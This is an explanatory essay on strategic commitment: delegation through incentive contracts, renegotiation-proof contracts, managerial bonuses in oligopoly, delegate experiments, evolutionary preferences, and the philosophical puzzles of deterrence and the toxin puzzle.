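A public contract that rewards toughness can commit a delegate to a hard line, but outsiders seldom see the contracts of the managers, lawyers and salespeople who bargain for others. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a secret contract can't create this commitment if the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a delegate. The game then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as it would without delegates. For example, the leader in the game above might claim to have hired a manager whose pay depends on Expanding. If the follower can't see the contract, the leader would do better to pay the manager for Holding. The follower can work this out, so it Holds.

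*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses an ultimatum game to show that threats can survive secrecy better than this. Player 1 can make a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. Player 2 would accept either rather than get nothing, so player 1 makes the low offer. Now suppose player 2 can pay to hire a delegate on one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays for accepting either. If player 1 saw a tough contract, it would make the high offer.

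If player 1 sees the delegate but not the contract, the result depends on what terms player 1 expects. In some equilibria it would expect a weak contract, so player 2 doesn't hire anyone. In others player 2 hires a delegate, usually or always on tough terms, and player 1 makes the high offer. This is consistent with Katz's result, because the high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game. That outcome depended on a threat to reject low offers. Player 2 had no reason to carry out the threat, but a delegate with a tough contract does. Player 2 also gains nothing by secretly softening the contract, since the delegate would accept the high offer for the same pay under either contract. In Bagwell's game, by contrast, the leader gives up 1 unit of payoff by Expanding even when the follower responds as it hoped, so it always has an incentive to secretly choose otherwise.

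Koçkesen and Ok argue that if player 2 hires a delegate, player 1 should expect the contract to be tough, because hiring costs money and a delegate with a weak contract would bring player 2 only the dollar it could have had without one. This argument is weaker if player 2 might have had another reason to hire. A company that sends a lawyer to a negotiation may simply want someone who knows the law, whereas the delegate in the model has no special skill or knowledge.

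A contract written for ordinary reasons can also help commit the delegate. Katz thought his conditions would usually fail in practice, and that terms meant only to motivate the delegate or share risk could then have this effect. Suppose firms in an industry pay their sales managers by commission to make them work hard. A rival who has never seen a particular manager's contract can guess that it includes a commission and expect the manager to fight for sales.

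### Cancelling the bet

Even if the seller of the house has seen the buyer's bet, she may be able to undo it. Schelling points out that she can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the $5,000 forfeit, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. A sale at $16,000 would bring the third party nothing, so even $100 is worth taking. Once released, the buyer could again pay up to $20,000. If the buyer and seller settled on $17,000, the seller would be $900 better off, after paying the third party $100, than if she had sold at $16,000.

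Schelling calls the forfeit a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost" because the $5,000 would go to someone instead of being destroyed. The buyer, the seller and the third party therefore still have $6,000 to divide between them. If all three can negotiate together, they still have to bargain over the split. The buyer can prevent this by making the negotiation expensive. He could bet with someone whom the seller would have to travel a long way to see, or with so many people that dealing with all of them would cost too much. Schelling also imagined institutions that would buy such claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. They would turn down the $100 to protect their future business.

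A bargainer can sometimes undo an opponent's commitment by argument alone. If a union has pledged to accept nothing less than a wage rise in line with productivity, management may be able to show that "productivity" is ambiguous. The union's members then can't tell whether their leaders have kept the pledge, so the leaders have less to lose by settling. Schelling adds that a bargainer should sometimes help an opponent find such an excuse, because an opponent who has decided to make a moderate concession may hold back if it would look like a surrender.

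### When the bound agent wants to be released

The agent may also want to cancel its own commitment. Suppose player 2 has hired a delegate on tough terms, and player 1 makes the low offer anyway. If the delegate rejects it, player 2 and the delegate lose a dollar they could have shared, so they have reason to write a new contract and accept the offer. If player 1 expects this, it will make the low offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, note that if nothing hinders renegotiation, contracts with third parties have no strategic effect. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, had found the same for a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market, if the firm and workers have no private information.

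A clause forbidding renegotiation is little help, because courts generally won't enforce it. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, quote Justice Cardozo's 1919 judgment on such a clause: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

A commitment made through a contract with a third party can survive renegotiation if the third party knows less than the committed agent. In an example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, player 1 makes an offer to player 2, who gets 3 by accepting a high offer, 1 by accepting a low offer and nothing by rejecting a low one. Player 2 has a contract with a third party who will learn whether player 2 accepted, but not what the offer was. Player 2 owes the third party 1 less if it rejects, which is just enough to make it willing to reject a low offer. After a low offer, player 2 and the third party would both gain from a new contract under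 which player 2 accepted and they shared the extra 1. But player 2 would also like to pay less after a high offer, and the third party can't tell which offer was made. If the third party assumes that the offer was high, it refuses a lower payment, so player 1 has to take the threat to reject a low offer seriously. In another of their examples, the third party's ignorance doesn't protect the commitment.

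Private information about costs can also preserve a weaker commitment. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen consider a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The competitor gets 0 if it stays out, −1 if it enters and the firm fights, and 2 if it enters and the firm accommodates it. An irrevocable contract with a third party could make the firm fight in every case, so the competitor would stay out. If the firm and the third party can renegotiate the contract, the firm can commit to fight only when its costs are low. When its costs are high, it gains more from accommodating, so it pays the third party the charge for doing so. A low-cost firm would like to reduce this charge, but the third party refuses because it can't tell such a firm from a high-cost one that would have paid in full. The competitor stays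 out only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that costs are low.

Attar and colleagues designed a contract that punishes attempts to renegotiate it. In their setting, an employer can't observe a worker's effort and therefore pays by results. This motivates the worker but exposes her to risk, so once she has done the work, both would gain by switching to fixed pay. If she expects the switch, she has less reason to work hard. To prevent this, the contract is run by a mechanism to which the worker can privately report any change the employer proposes. The mechanism then randomly improves or worsens her terms under the original contract and shows only her the result. She accepts the employer's proposal only if her original terms got worse, which makes proposing a change not worthwhile for the employer. Attar and colleagues wrote a working example as a *smart contract*, a program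 on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically. Their main model has no outsider for the contract to influence, so it doesn't show whether the design could hold a bargainer to a threat.

### What would prove a commitment?

A person's assurance that they have made up their mind proves little. Schelling suggests that a buyer who feels firmly resolved to pay no more than $16,000 may not know what he would do if the seller refused. A commitment is more convincing if the other side can see that the person cannot undo it, as with someone who visibly carries explosives that an attack would certainly set off. If the person has staked their reputation, outsiders need to see both the original demand and the final settlement to know whether the person backed down.

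A firm can show a rival its contract, but the rival also needs to know that the firm hasn't signed another one cancelling it, and won't later. It is hard to prove that no such agreement exists. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts with capital investment, which a firm can't undo simply by getting another party to agree. A rival can see a new factory, and the firm can't easily get back the money it spent. If the firm must rely on a contract, Schelling's reasoning about bets suggests that a debt to thousands of bondholders would be better evidence of commitment than a loan from one bank, because it would be harder to renegotiate.

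The other side may be able to read the instructions that will determine a program's choice. It also has to know that this version of the program will make the decision, and that the owner can't replace or override it. A smart contract can come close to this if its code is public and nobody can change it. But it can enforce only terms that it can check. A smart contract could hold the house buyer's $5,000 and pay it out if the house sold for more than $16,000, but it would need a source for the price. The buyer and seller could report a sale at $16,000 and settle the rest in cash.

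## Why send a negotiator who wants something different?

If rivals can see a delegate's contract and expect it to last, a principal can gain by putting someone with different goals in charge. Economists call this strategic delegation. They have studied it mostly in companies, where the owners want profit and decide what to pay their managers for. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) all built models of this kind. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd concluded that when a few firms compete and their managers know one another's incentives, owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it.

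### A bonus for sales

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit. If they make *Q* units in total, the price is 100 − *Q*. Each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's choice.

If firm 1 makes *q*₁ units and firm 2 makes *q*₂, firm 1's profit is (60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁. For a given *q*₂, firm 1 earns the most by making *q*₁ = 30 − *q*₂/2 units, and the same rule holds for firm 2 with the outputs swapped. Both rules hold only when each firm makes 20 units. The price is then 60, and each firm earns a profit of 20 on each of its 20 units, or 400 in total.

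Under these rules, firm 2 makes half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from firm 1. Firm 1 would therefore like firm 2 to expect more than 20. But announcing 30 would not be credible, because if firm 2 cut its output to 15 in response, firm 1 would do best to make 22.5, not 30.

Owner 1 can instead hire a manager and tie the manager's pay to a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. If the price is *P*, the manager maximises

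α(*P* − 40)*q*₁ + (1 − α)*Pq*₁ = (*P* − 40α)*q*₁.

This is what a profit-maximiser with a unit cost of 40α would do. With α = 0.625, the manager treats the cost as 25 and makes 37.5 − *q*₂/2 units. Firm 2 has no such manager and still makes 30 − *q*₁/2. Both rules now hold when firm 1 makes 30 and firm 2 makes 15. The price falls to 55, so owner 1 earns 15 × 30 = 450 and owner 2 earns 15 × 15 = 225. No other weight would earn owner 1 more, because owner 1's profit, given how firm 2 responds, is (30 − *q*₁/2)*q*₁, which peaks at *q*₁ = 30.

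As in Bagwell's game, owner 1 gives up some profit even when the commitment works, because with firm 2 making 15, an output of 22.5 would earn owner 1 about 506. If firm 2 didn't know about the contract and kept making 20, the manager would make 27.5 and owner 1 would earn about 344, less than with no manager.

Owner 2 can hire a manager too. If that manager treats the cost as *k*, firm 2 makes (100 − *k* − *q*₁)/2 units. Substituting this into owner 1's profit gives (10 + *k*/2 − *q*₁/2)*q*₁, which is highest when *q*₁ = 10 + *k*/2. The owners are in the same position, so in equilibrium both managers treat the cost as the same *k*, and each firm makes (100 − *k*)/3 units. The two expressions for output are equal when *k* = 28, which means a weight of 0.7 on profit. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price is 52, and each owner earns 12 × 24 = 288.

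Both owners would have been better off without the bonuses, but neither wants to be the only one not offering them. The table shows what the owners earn if each can either pay their manager for profit alone or offer the bonus that makes the manager treat the cost as 28.

| | Owner 2 pays for profit | Owner 2 adds a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 pays for profit** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Owner 1 adds a sales bonus** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

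Owner 1 earns more by offering the bonus, whatever owner 2 does. If owner 2 doesn't offer one, owner 1 earns 448 instead of 400, and if owner 2 does, owner 1 earns 288 instead of 256. Owner 2 faces the same choice, so both offer the bonus and each earns 288 instead of 400. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side has an action that is better for it whatever the other does, but both do worse if both take it than if neither does. Customers gain because the price drops from 60 to 52.

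The distortion can be large. If the unit cost were 10 instead of 40, Fershtman and Judd's formula would put a negative weight on profit, and managers would behave as though they received a subsidy of 8 for each unit they made. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it pays its manager for profit alone. The distortion is also smaller in an industry with many firms. *Managerial incentives and polluting inputs under imperfect competition* (Claude and Tidball, 2019) gives a formula by which managers in the example would treat the unit cost of 40 as about 35 with ten firms and as more than 39 with a hundred.

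The owners could instead order their managers to make 20 units each. If both did, neither could influence the other's output, and earning 400 each would be an equilibrium. Fershtman and Judd reply that owners write contracts before they know how strong demand will be, so they want managers who can adjust. But a manager who is free to adjust to demand will also adjust to a rival's bonus, which gives the rival's owner a reason to offer one. They concede that without such uncertainty, the equilibrium with bonuses is much less appealing.

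### When firms set prices

The result reverses if the firms set prices. Suppose they sell similar but not identical products, and each unit still costs 40. Suppose also that a firm charging *p* while its rival charges *p*′ sells 86 − *p* + *p*′/2 units. A profit-maximising firm then charges 63 + *p*′/4. If both firms do this, each charges 84, sells 44 units and earns (84 − 40) × 44 = 1,936.

A firm now responds to a higher price from its rival by raising its own. Each owner therefore wants the rival to expect a high price, and should penalise the manager for sales rather than send one who chases them. In equilibrium, managers put a weight of 1.15 on profit and −0.15 on revenue, so they treat the cost as 46.

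| | Owner 2 pays for profit | Owner 2 penalises sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 pays for profit** | 1,936, 1,936 | 2,007, 1,945 |
| **Owner 1 penalises sales** | 1,945, 2,007 | 2,016, 2,016 |

An owner who makes a manager compete less aggressively gains a little, and the other owner gains more. When both owners do this, each firm charges 88, sells 42 units and earns 2,016. These gains come at customers' expense, because the price has risen part of the way towards 106, the price the firms would choose if they colluded.

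An owner's choice of manager therefore depends on how the other side will react. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, show that an owner makes the manager less aggressive against a rival that sets prices and more aggressive against one that sets quantities, regardless of which its own firm sets.

They also let owners tie managers' pay to the rival's profit. In one case of their model, with zero costs and products about as similar as those above, owners give the rival's profit a weight of one third when firms set prices. When firms set quantities, the weight is minus one fifth, so managers gain by hurting the rival. Without delegation, the price would be about 0.67 when firms set prices and 0.80 when they set quantities. With delegation, it is 0.75 in both cases because the owners' adjustments cancel the difference.

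### Do owners really do this?

Some companies pay managers for something other than profit. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, found that General Motors, Ford and Morgan Stanley told shareholders in 2004 that executives' pay depended partly on market share. In June 2005, General Motors' discounts to buyers averaged $7,032 per vehicle, while several carmakers were making little or no operating profit. Ritz argues that a bonus for market share suits owners better than one for sales revenue because it also makes a manager less likely to give way to rivals, though owners still face a milder prisoner's dilemma.

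Ritz admits that these examples are selective. Boards might also reward market share for reasons unrelated to rivals' reactions, such as a belief that large firms will be more profitable later.

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the theory directly with 72 students in Berlin. Their game was the quantity-setting example above with the cost already subtracted. In each of 15 "years", owners chose whether to pay their managers for profit alone or add the equilibrium sales bonus. Everyone saw the contracts, and the managers then chose outputs of 16, 20, 24 or 28. The experiment had three versions, with 180 owner choices in each, and owners chose the bonus only 17.8, 16.1 and 26.7 percent of the time. In one version nobody chose it in the last five years, although owners met a new rival every year.

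Huck and colleagues attribute the owners' reluctance to use the bonus to how the managers behaved. When only one manager had a bonus, that manager should have made 28 units and the other 16. Instead, the manager with the bonus made fewer than 28, and the other made many more than 16. Against a rival that stays at 20, an owner whose manager makes 28 earns 336, less than the 400 available without a bonus. Given how the managers behaved, the owners who avoided the bonus were right. Cooperation is another possible reason, since people often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, but it explains the results less well. Cooperation in such experiments usually declines with practice, whereas in two of the three versions owners chose the bonus less and less often.

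In the envelope experiment, by contrast, most followers did give way to a leader who had expanded, but they were responding to a decision already made. The managers in Berlin had to work out how a contract would change a decision their rival had yet to make, and they may also have disliked accepting the smaller share. A later experiment, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), gave owners a wider choice. Owners often rewarded managers for outperforming the rival, but the managers' output did not respond to the type of contract or its terms. Strategic delegation needs a rival who understands the delegate's incentives and yields to them, which the managers in these two experiments did not reliably do.

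### Patient negotiators and strict central bankers

The same reasoning applies to bargaining. Ritz recalls Schelling's example of a country that conspicuously hands authority to a military commander whose motives are well known. The house buyer could likewise replace the $5,000 bet with a representative who would be ashamed to pay more than $16,000.

A representative can also help by being patient. In a well-known model by Rubinstein (1982), two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes a deal less valuable to them. Suppose the buyer makes the first offer, the $6,000 surplus is at stake, and each round of delay costs either side 10 percent. Let *x* be the buyer's share when the buyer makes the offer, and *y* the seller's share when she does. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

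1 − *x* = 0.9*y* and 1 − *y* = 0.9*x*.

The solution is *x* = 0.526, which gives the buyer $3,158. Suppose the buyer instead sends a representative who receives a fixed fraction of the buyer's gain and loses only 5 percent from each round of delay. The second equation becomes 1 − *y* = 0.95*x*, and *x* rises to 0.690, or $4,138. The seller accepts the first offer in both cases, so the representative never has to wait. The buyer is about $980 better off before paying the representative, though no more patient than before.

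Governments have a similar reason to hand monetary policy to someone stricter on inflation than they are. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are set, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so a government that cares about jobs is tempted to create it. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does.

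A simplified version shows how much stricter the banker should be. Let employment exceed its normal level by *y* = π − *e* + *s*, where π is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expected. The shock *s* is +2 or −2 with equal probability, and only the banker sees it before acting. Society would like π to be 0 and *y* to be 2, and its loss is π² + (*y* − 2)². The banker minimises π² + *b*(*y* − 2)², so a banker with *b* = 1 has society's own goals and one with *b* = 0 cares only about inflation. The banker's best choice is

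π = *b*(*e* + 2 − *s*)/(1 + *b*).

People expect the average of this, which makes *e* = 2*b*.

| Banker | Average inflation | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares society's goals (*b* = 1) | 2 | 10 |
| Stricter (*b* = ½) | 1 | 7.2 |
| Cares only about inflation (*b* = 0) | 0 | 8 |

Average employment is the same with all three bankers. Society does better with a banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but the strictest banker does nothing to soften the shocks, which does more harm than the last point of inflation would. The arrangement also works as a commitment only if the government cannot easily overrule or dismiss the banker, because the government would want to overrule them once people have agreed on their wages.

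### Delegates in the ultimatum game

Delegates can also change a negotiation in ways unrelated to commitment. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game in which either the proposer or the responder could act through a delegate. The proposer does not need a commitment device, because the game already allows a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Proposers still received a significantly larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use one or chose to.

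Fershtman (2007), in *Delegated Trust*, later suggested two explanations. Responders may accept a low offer more easily when it comes from a third party, or they may hesitate to reject it because that would punish the delegate as well. Either way, the proposer does best to reward the delegate for making low offers. The delegate's pay did not come out of the money being divided, according to Sutan and Vranceanu in *Lying about Delegation*, so the experiment doesn't show whether a delegate is worth the cost.

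Responders also gained from having a delegate, who could serve as a commitment to reject low offers. But when the proposer could not observe the delegation, it reduced the responder's share, apparently because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer. Katz's argument about secret contracts implies that a hidden delegate should have made no difference.

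Sutan and Vranceanu tested whether a proposer needs a real delegate. In their experiment, proposers could make the decision themselves and claim that someone else had made it. Many did, and responders accepted poor offers more readily when such lies were possible. About 20 percent of the people asked to pose as the decision-maker refused. If a fake delegate helps a proposer, the benefit must come at least partly from shifting the blame, because pretending to delegate doesn't bind anyone.

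A delegate with no stake in the outcome may be fairer than the principal would like. In Fershtman's 2007 experiment, one student could send up to 100 points to another. The points tripled on the way, and the recipient decided how many to send back. Recipients who decided for themselves returned 49 points on average. When a neutral agent on a fixed fee decided instead, the average was 112.5, and even agents introduced as the recipient's representative returned about 75. The groups were small, with 10 pairs in the version without agents. Still, it seems that a principal who wants a tough delegate has to choose someone tough or pay the delegate to be tough.

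Even people who can commit directly seem reluctant to use the full advantage. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which responders could bind themselves in advance to reject offers. In theory, this gives a responder the same incentives as the proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game. Responders used this power but demanded less than proposers did in the ordinary game.

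### Evolution as the principal

Natural selection can take the owner's place. It favours whatever brings material success, such as food or offspring, but the animal or person makes decisions based on its own preferences, which need not match its material interests. Güth and Yaari (1992) analysed this possibility in what economists now call the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In this approach, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material success, and the preferences of successful individuals spread.

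The quantity-setting firms can illustrate this if profit stands for material success. Suppose everyone in a large population maximises profit and earns 400 from each encounter, and then a few newcomers arrive who treat the cost as 28. If others can see a newcomer's preferences, they cut their output to 16 when they meet it. The newcomer makes 28 units and earns 448, so its preferences spread even though they don't match its material interest.

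If nobody can see what a newcomer is like, others still make 20 because they expect to meet someone ordinary. Given its preferences, the newcomer's best output is then 26, and it earns 14 × 26 = 364. This is below 400, so the same preferences now die out. In the intermediate case, others recognise the newcomer some of the time, and it knows when they have. It then earns more than 400 on average if they recognise it in more than about 43 percent of encounters.

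Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied two-person games more generally and found that when individuals can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. The visible newcomers would eventually take over and earn only 288 from meeting each other, but others could then invade their population if any kind of preference can arise. For example, an invader might produce 24 when facing the new majority, as they do among themselves, but 15 when facing its own kind. It would earn 288 against the majority and 450 with its own kind, so it would spread. Visible preferences can therefore reward cooperation as well as aggression.

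Dekel and colleagues found that when players cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Someone who departs from their material best response then ends up with a lower payoff and gets no concession in return. This is why the commitment theory of emotions depends on visible signs such as blushing.

Preferences that others cannot observe can depart from material interest and still survive if they never affect what anyone does. Suppose everyone in a population makes generous offers in the ultimatum game. A responder who would angrily reject a low offer does just as well as one who would accept it, because neither ever receives one. Selection therefore neither favors nor eliminates the anger until someone makes a low offer. The angry responder then earns less than the other by rejecting it.

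## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

An angry responder rejects a low offer without asking whether this is wise, but an agent that does ask may find that it can't justify carrying out its threat. Suppose nation N has a rival with nuclear weapons. N assigns a utility of 0 to peace, −60 to an attack it doesn't answer, and −100 to an attack followed by retaliation, which would kill millions more people and help nobody. If N doesn't intend to retaliate, there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will attack, so N's expected utility is −30. If N really intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 5 percent and its expected utility rises to −5.

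N therefore has good reason to want this intention. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating leaves N with −100 instead of −60. A rival that knows N always does what is best at the time won't believe the threat, and N is back to expecting −30. An automatic launch system would solve the problem by taking away N's option of holding back. Philosophers have mostly asked whether N could do as well without one, just by resolving to retaliate.

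### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described the moral side of the problem using cases in which a defender can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people if it happens. The intention would very likely deter the attack, and the threatened harm is not much greater than the harm prevented. But if the attack came, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Bluffing must also be unlikely to work, perhaps because the rival has good spies. Kavka thought few real cases would meet all these conditions, since bluffing usually has some chance of working. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, went further and called the case "completely bogus" as a picture of American nuclear policy.

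Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. Many moral philosophers have assumed the opposite, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. This assumption is usually safe, because an intention matters mainly for the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also affects the rival, and if it works, the act never takes place.

The next paradox is that a rational and morally good defender can't form the intention to retaliate, even though forming it would be right. The defender could pledge to retaliate, but it would still see conclusive reasons not to, and a rational agent's intentions depend on what it believes it has reason to do. A vengeful defender could form the intention.

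Kavka concluded that it could be right for a good agent to corrupt itself, for instance through a re-education programme that made it willing to retaliate. Strategists had already suggested handing the decision to a machine or to someone eager to punish, and Kavka added that an agent's future self can serve as this kind of delegate. By the same reasoning, a nation already vengeful enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming.

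Kavka was writing about morality, but Lewis points out a parallel puzzle about rationality, since forming an intention can serve an agent's ends even when fulfilling it would not. The two puzzles are nearly the same for N, because N's own values give weight to the lives it would take.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, showed that the difficulty doesn't depend on threats or morality. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the money arrives by ten the next morning. The person is then free to keep the money without drinking the toxin.

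Someone who plans at midnight to change their mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink, so the money is harder to win than it looks. The person's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests a commitment that takes effect if they don't drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill them or signing a contract to give everything they own to their least favourite political party. The billionaire's terms forbid this, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, the person can only mutter "I will drink that toxin" and hope that this produces the intention.

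Kavka inferred that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than orders people can give themselves. The person has strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so they cannot form the intention, just as they could not come to believe something false because someone offered to pay them for it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* defends a more exact version of this constraint, on which agents cannot intend an act if they believe that, when the time comes, they will have no motivating reason that could explain their doing it intentionally.

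The constraint has some appeal because it explains why one variant of the puzzle is easy. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, quotes an example from the philosopher Howard Sobel, who offers someone a nickel for intending now to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. Most people could form that intention because they have nothing against handing over a pencil, whereas they have a strong reason not to drink the toxin.

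If Kavka is right, N can't deter its rival just by deciding to retaliate. It has to bluff or use a device that changes either its options or the agent making the choice. A bluff can work when nobody can read minds perfectly. According to Wapner (2024), current estimates put the accuracy of lie detection at 70 to 80 percent. If the billionaire's scanner were right 75 percent of the time, a person who falsely claimed the intention would collect $250,000 on average and never be ill. But someone who sincerely intended to drink would collect $750,000 on average, so rational people would still do worse than people who could form the intention.

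### Sticking to a plan

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, holds that it is rational to drink the toxin. The argument starts with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help only if they expect help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, has no reputation left to protect and is a poor liar. A farmer who always does what is best at the time won't return the help. The neighbour can foresee this, so each harvests alone.

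Gauthier thinks the farmer should compare whole courses of action. The farmer can harvest alone, or can sincerely assure the neighbour of help and then give it. It would be better to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but nobody can choose that as a plan, because an assurance is not sincere if the giver plans to break it. The best plan the farmer can choose includes helping the neighbour, and Gauthier takes this to be a sufficient reason to help. More generally, Gauthier judges a way of making decisions by how well an agent's life goes when the agent uses it, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to.

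The same reasoning applies to the toxin. Most people would agree to spend a night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to pour the toxin down their throat in the morning, if this were the only way to get the million. Deciding to drink the toxin is an easier way to get the same money, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. On this view, the agent's options and values stay the same, but its new plan gives it a reason to act.

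Gauthier had applied this view to threats in 1984, arguing that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reports an objection by Mark Vorobej. N's best intention before an attack is to retaliate, but after an attack it is to hold back, because retaliating could then only cause more deaths. The principle that led N to adopt the intention to retaliate now gives N a reason to drop it. If N can foresee this, it can't rationally form that intention at all. *Preference's Progress* (1991), also by MacIntosh, makes a similar objection about cooperation. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do best to become someone who doesn't return help.

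By 1994, Gauthier had given up his general defence of threats but still defended assurances. His new test is whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than never having made it. The farmer passes, because harvesting together and returning the help is still better than harvesting alone. Retaliation fails the test because it gives N −100, and the worst N could have expected without the threat was −60, from an unanswered attack. Carrying out a failed threat will nearly always fail, because it leaves people worse off than the outcome they made the threat to prevent.

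The test also rules out some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, the farmer gets 5 by harvesting alone. If the two harvest together and the farmer returns the help, the farmer has an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0, for an average of 6.4. The neighbour gets 9 by working alone, 10 if they both help, and 0 if the farmer takes the help and doesn't return it. An assurance that lapses if the farmer is unlucky is worth only 8 on average to the neighbour, who will refuse it. The farmer would like to give an unconditional assurance, but if the farmer ended up with 0, never giving it would have been better, so under the new test it wouldn't be rational to keep it.

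Gauthier avoids part of this problem by letting agents adopt policies. Suppose a firm's policy is to threaten a price war against any rival that undercuts it. Nine rivals back down, earning the firm 10 each time, and fighting the tenth costs it 30. Even after the fight, the policy has earned the firm 60, so it is rational to fight. If the fight cost 1,000, it would wipe out the policy's gains, and the firm could not rationally fight. Gauthier calls such threats apocalyptic and holds that a rational agent can't sincerely make them. N's threat is probably apocalyptic, even though making it would raise N's prospects from −30 to −5. Gauthier admits that no account of rational choice can guarantee that an agent's acts look best from every point in time.

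Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) develops a related view called resolute choice. An agent that expects to abandon its plan can settle for a worse plan or bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did with ropes. A resolute agent adopts the plan it judges best and follows it because it has adopted it. McClennen's best argument is that a resolute agent doesn't have to give up anything to bind itself. Strotz's impatient saver, for example, could wait for the larger reward without arranging a fine, and would end up better off.

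That argument works best when the agent benefits from its resolve both early and late. After an attack, N gains nothing from being resolute, and its earlier prospects no longer help it. In the second of the 1991 papers and elsewhere, MacIntosh also argues that a plan or resolution can't by itself make it rational to do what is worse by the agent's current preferences. A resolute agent has to treat having adopted a plan as a reason to follow it, and anyone who accepts the ordinary account of rationality will ask why that is a reason.

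### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that N should make itself retaliate, but that retaliating would still be irrational. He illustrates this with a robbery, drawing on Schelling's suggestion that irrationality can be an advantage. A man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him, and if the owner refuses, the robber may shoot a child to show that he is serious. The owner takes a drug that causes brief but extreme irrationality, and begs the robber to kill the children the owner loves. Threats no longer have any effect, so the robber may as well leave.

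Taking the drug was rational because it gave the family the best chance of surviving, but Parfit doesn't think this makes the owner's behaviour under the drug rational. Lewis takes the same view of deterrence. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so we can recommend the first and condemn the second without contradiction. On this account, the agent's rationality has changed. N was right, beforehand, to turn itself into an agent that will do the wrong thing if deterrence fails.

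Gauthier objects that this makes rationality self-defeating, because a rational agent would have to bypass its own rationality to get what it wants. The agent would also need a specific kind of irrationality. N would have to retaliate after an attack without becoming more likely to start a war, whereas Parfit's drug might lead the owner to hurt someone before the police arrive. The most useful way for the agent to be irrational would be to convince itself that it should carry out its best plan, which Gauthier already believes. Gauthier and his opponent could therefore recommend the same behaviour and disagree only about whether it is rational. Lewis denies that this is a quibble over words, because calling an act irrational means claiming that the agent should not do it.

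### Coming to want revenge

MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier's critics that a rational act has to be the best one by the agent's preferences at the time. He concludes that N should change its preferences. Before an attack, N wants as little harm as possible, and the best way to get this is to come to prefer retaliating over leaving an attack unanswered. If the attack came, N would retaliate because it wanted to, and its choice would be rational in the ordinary sense. The rival could foresee this, so the threat would be credible.

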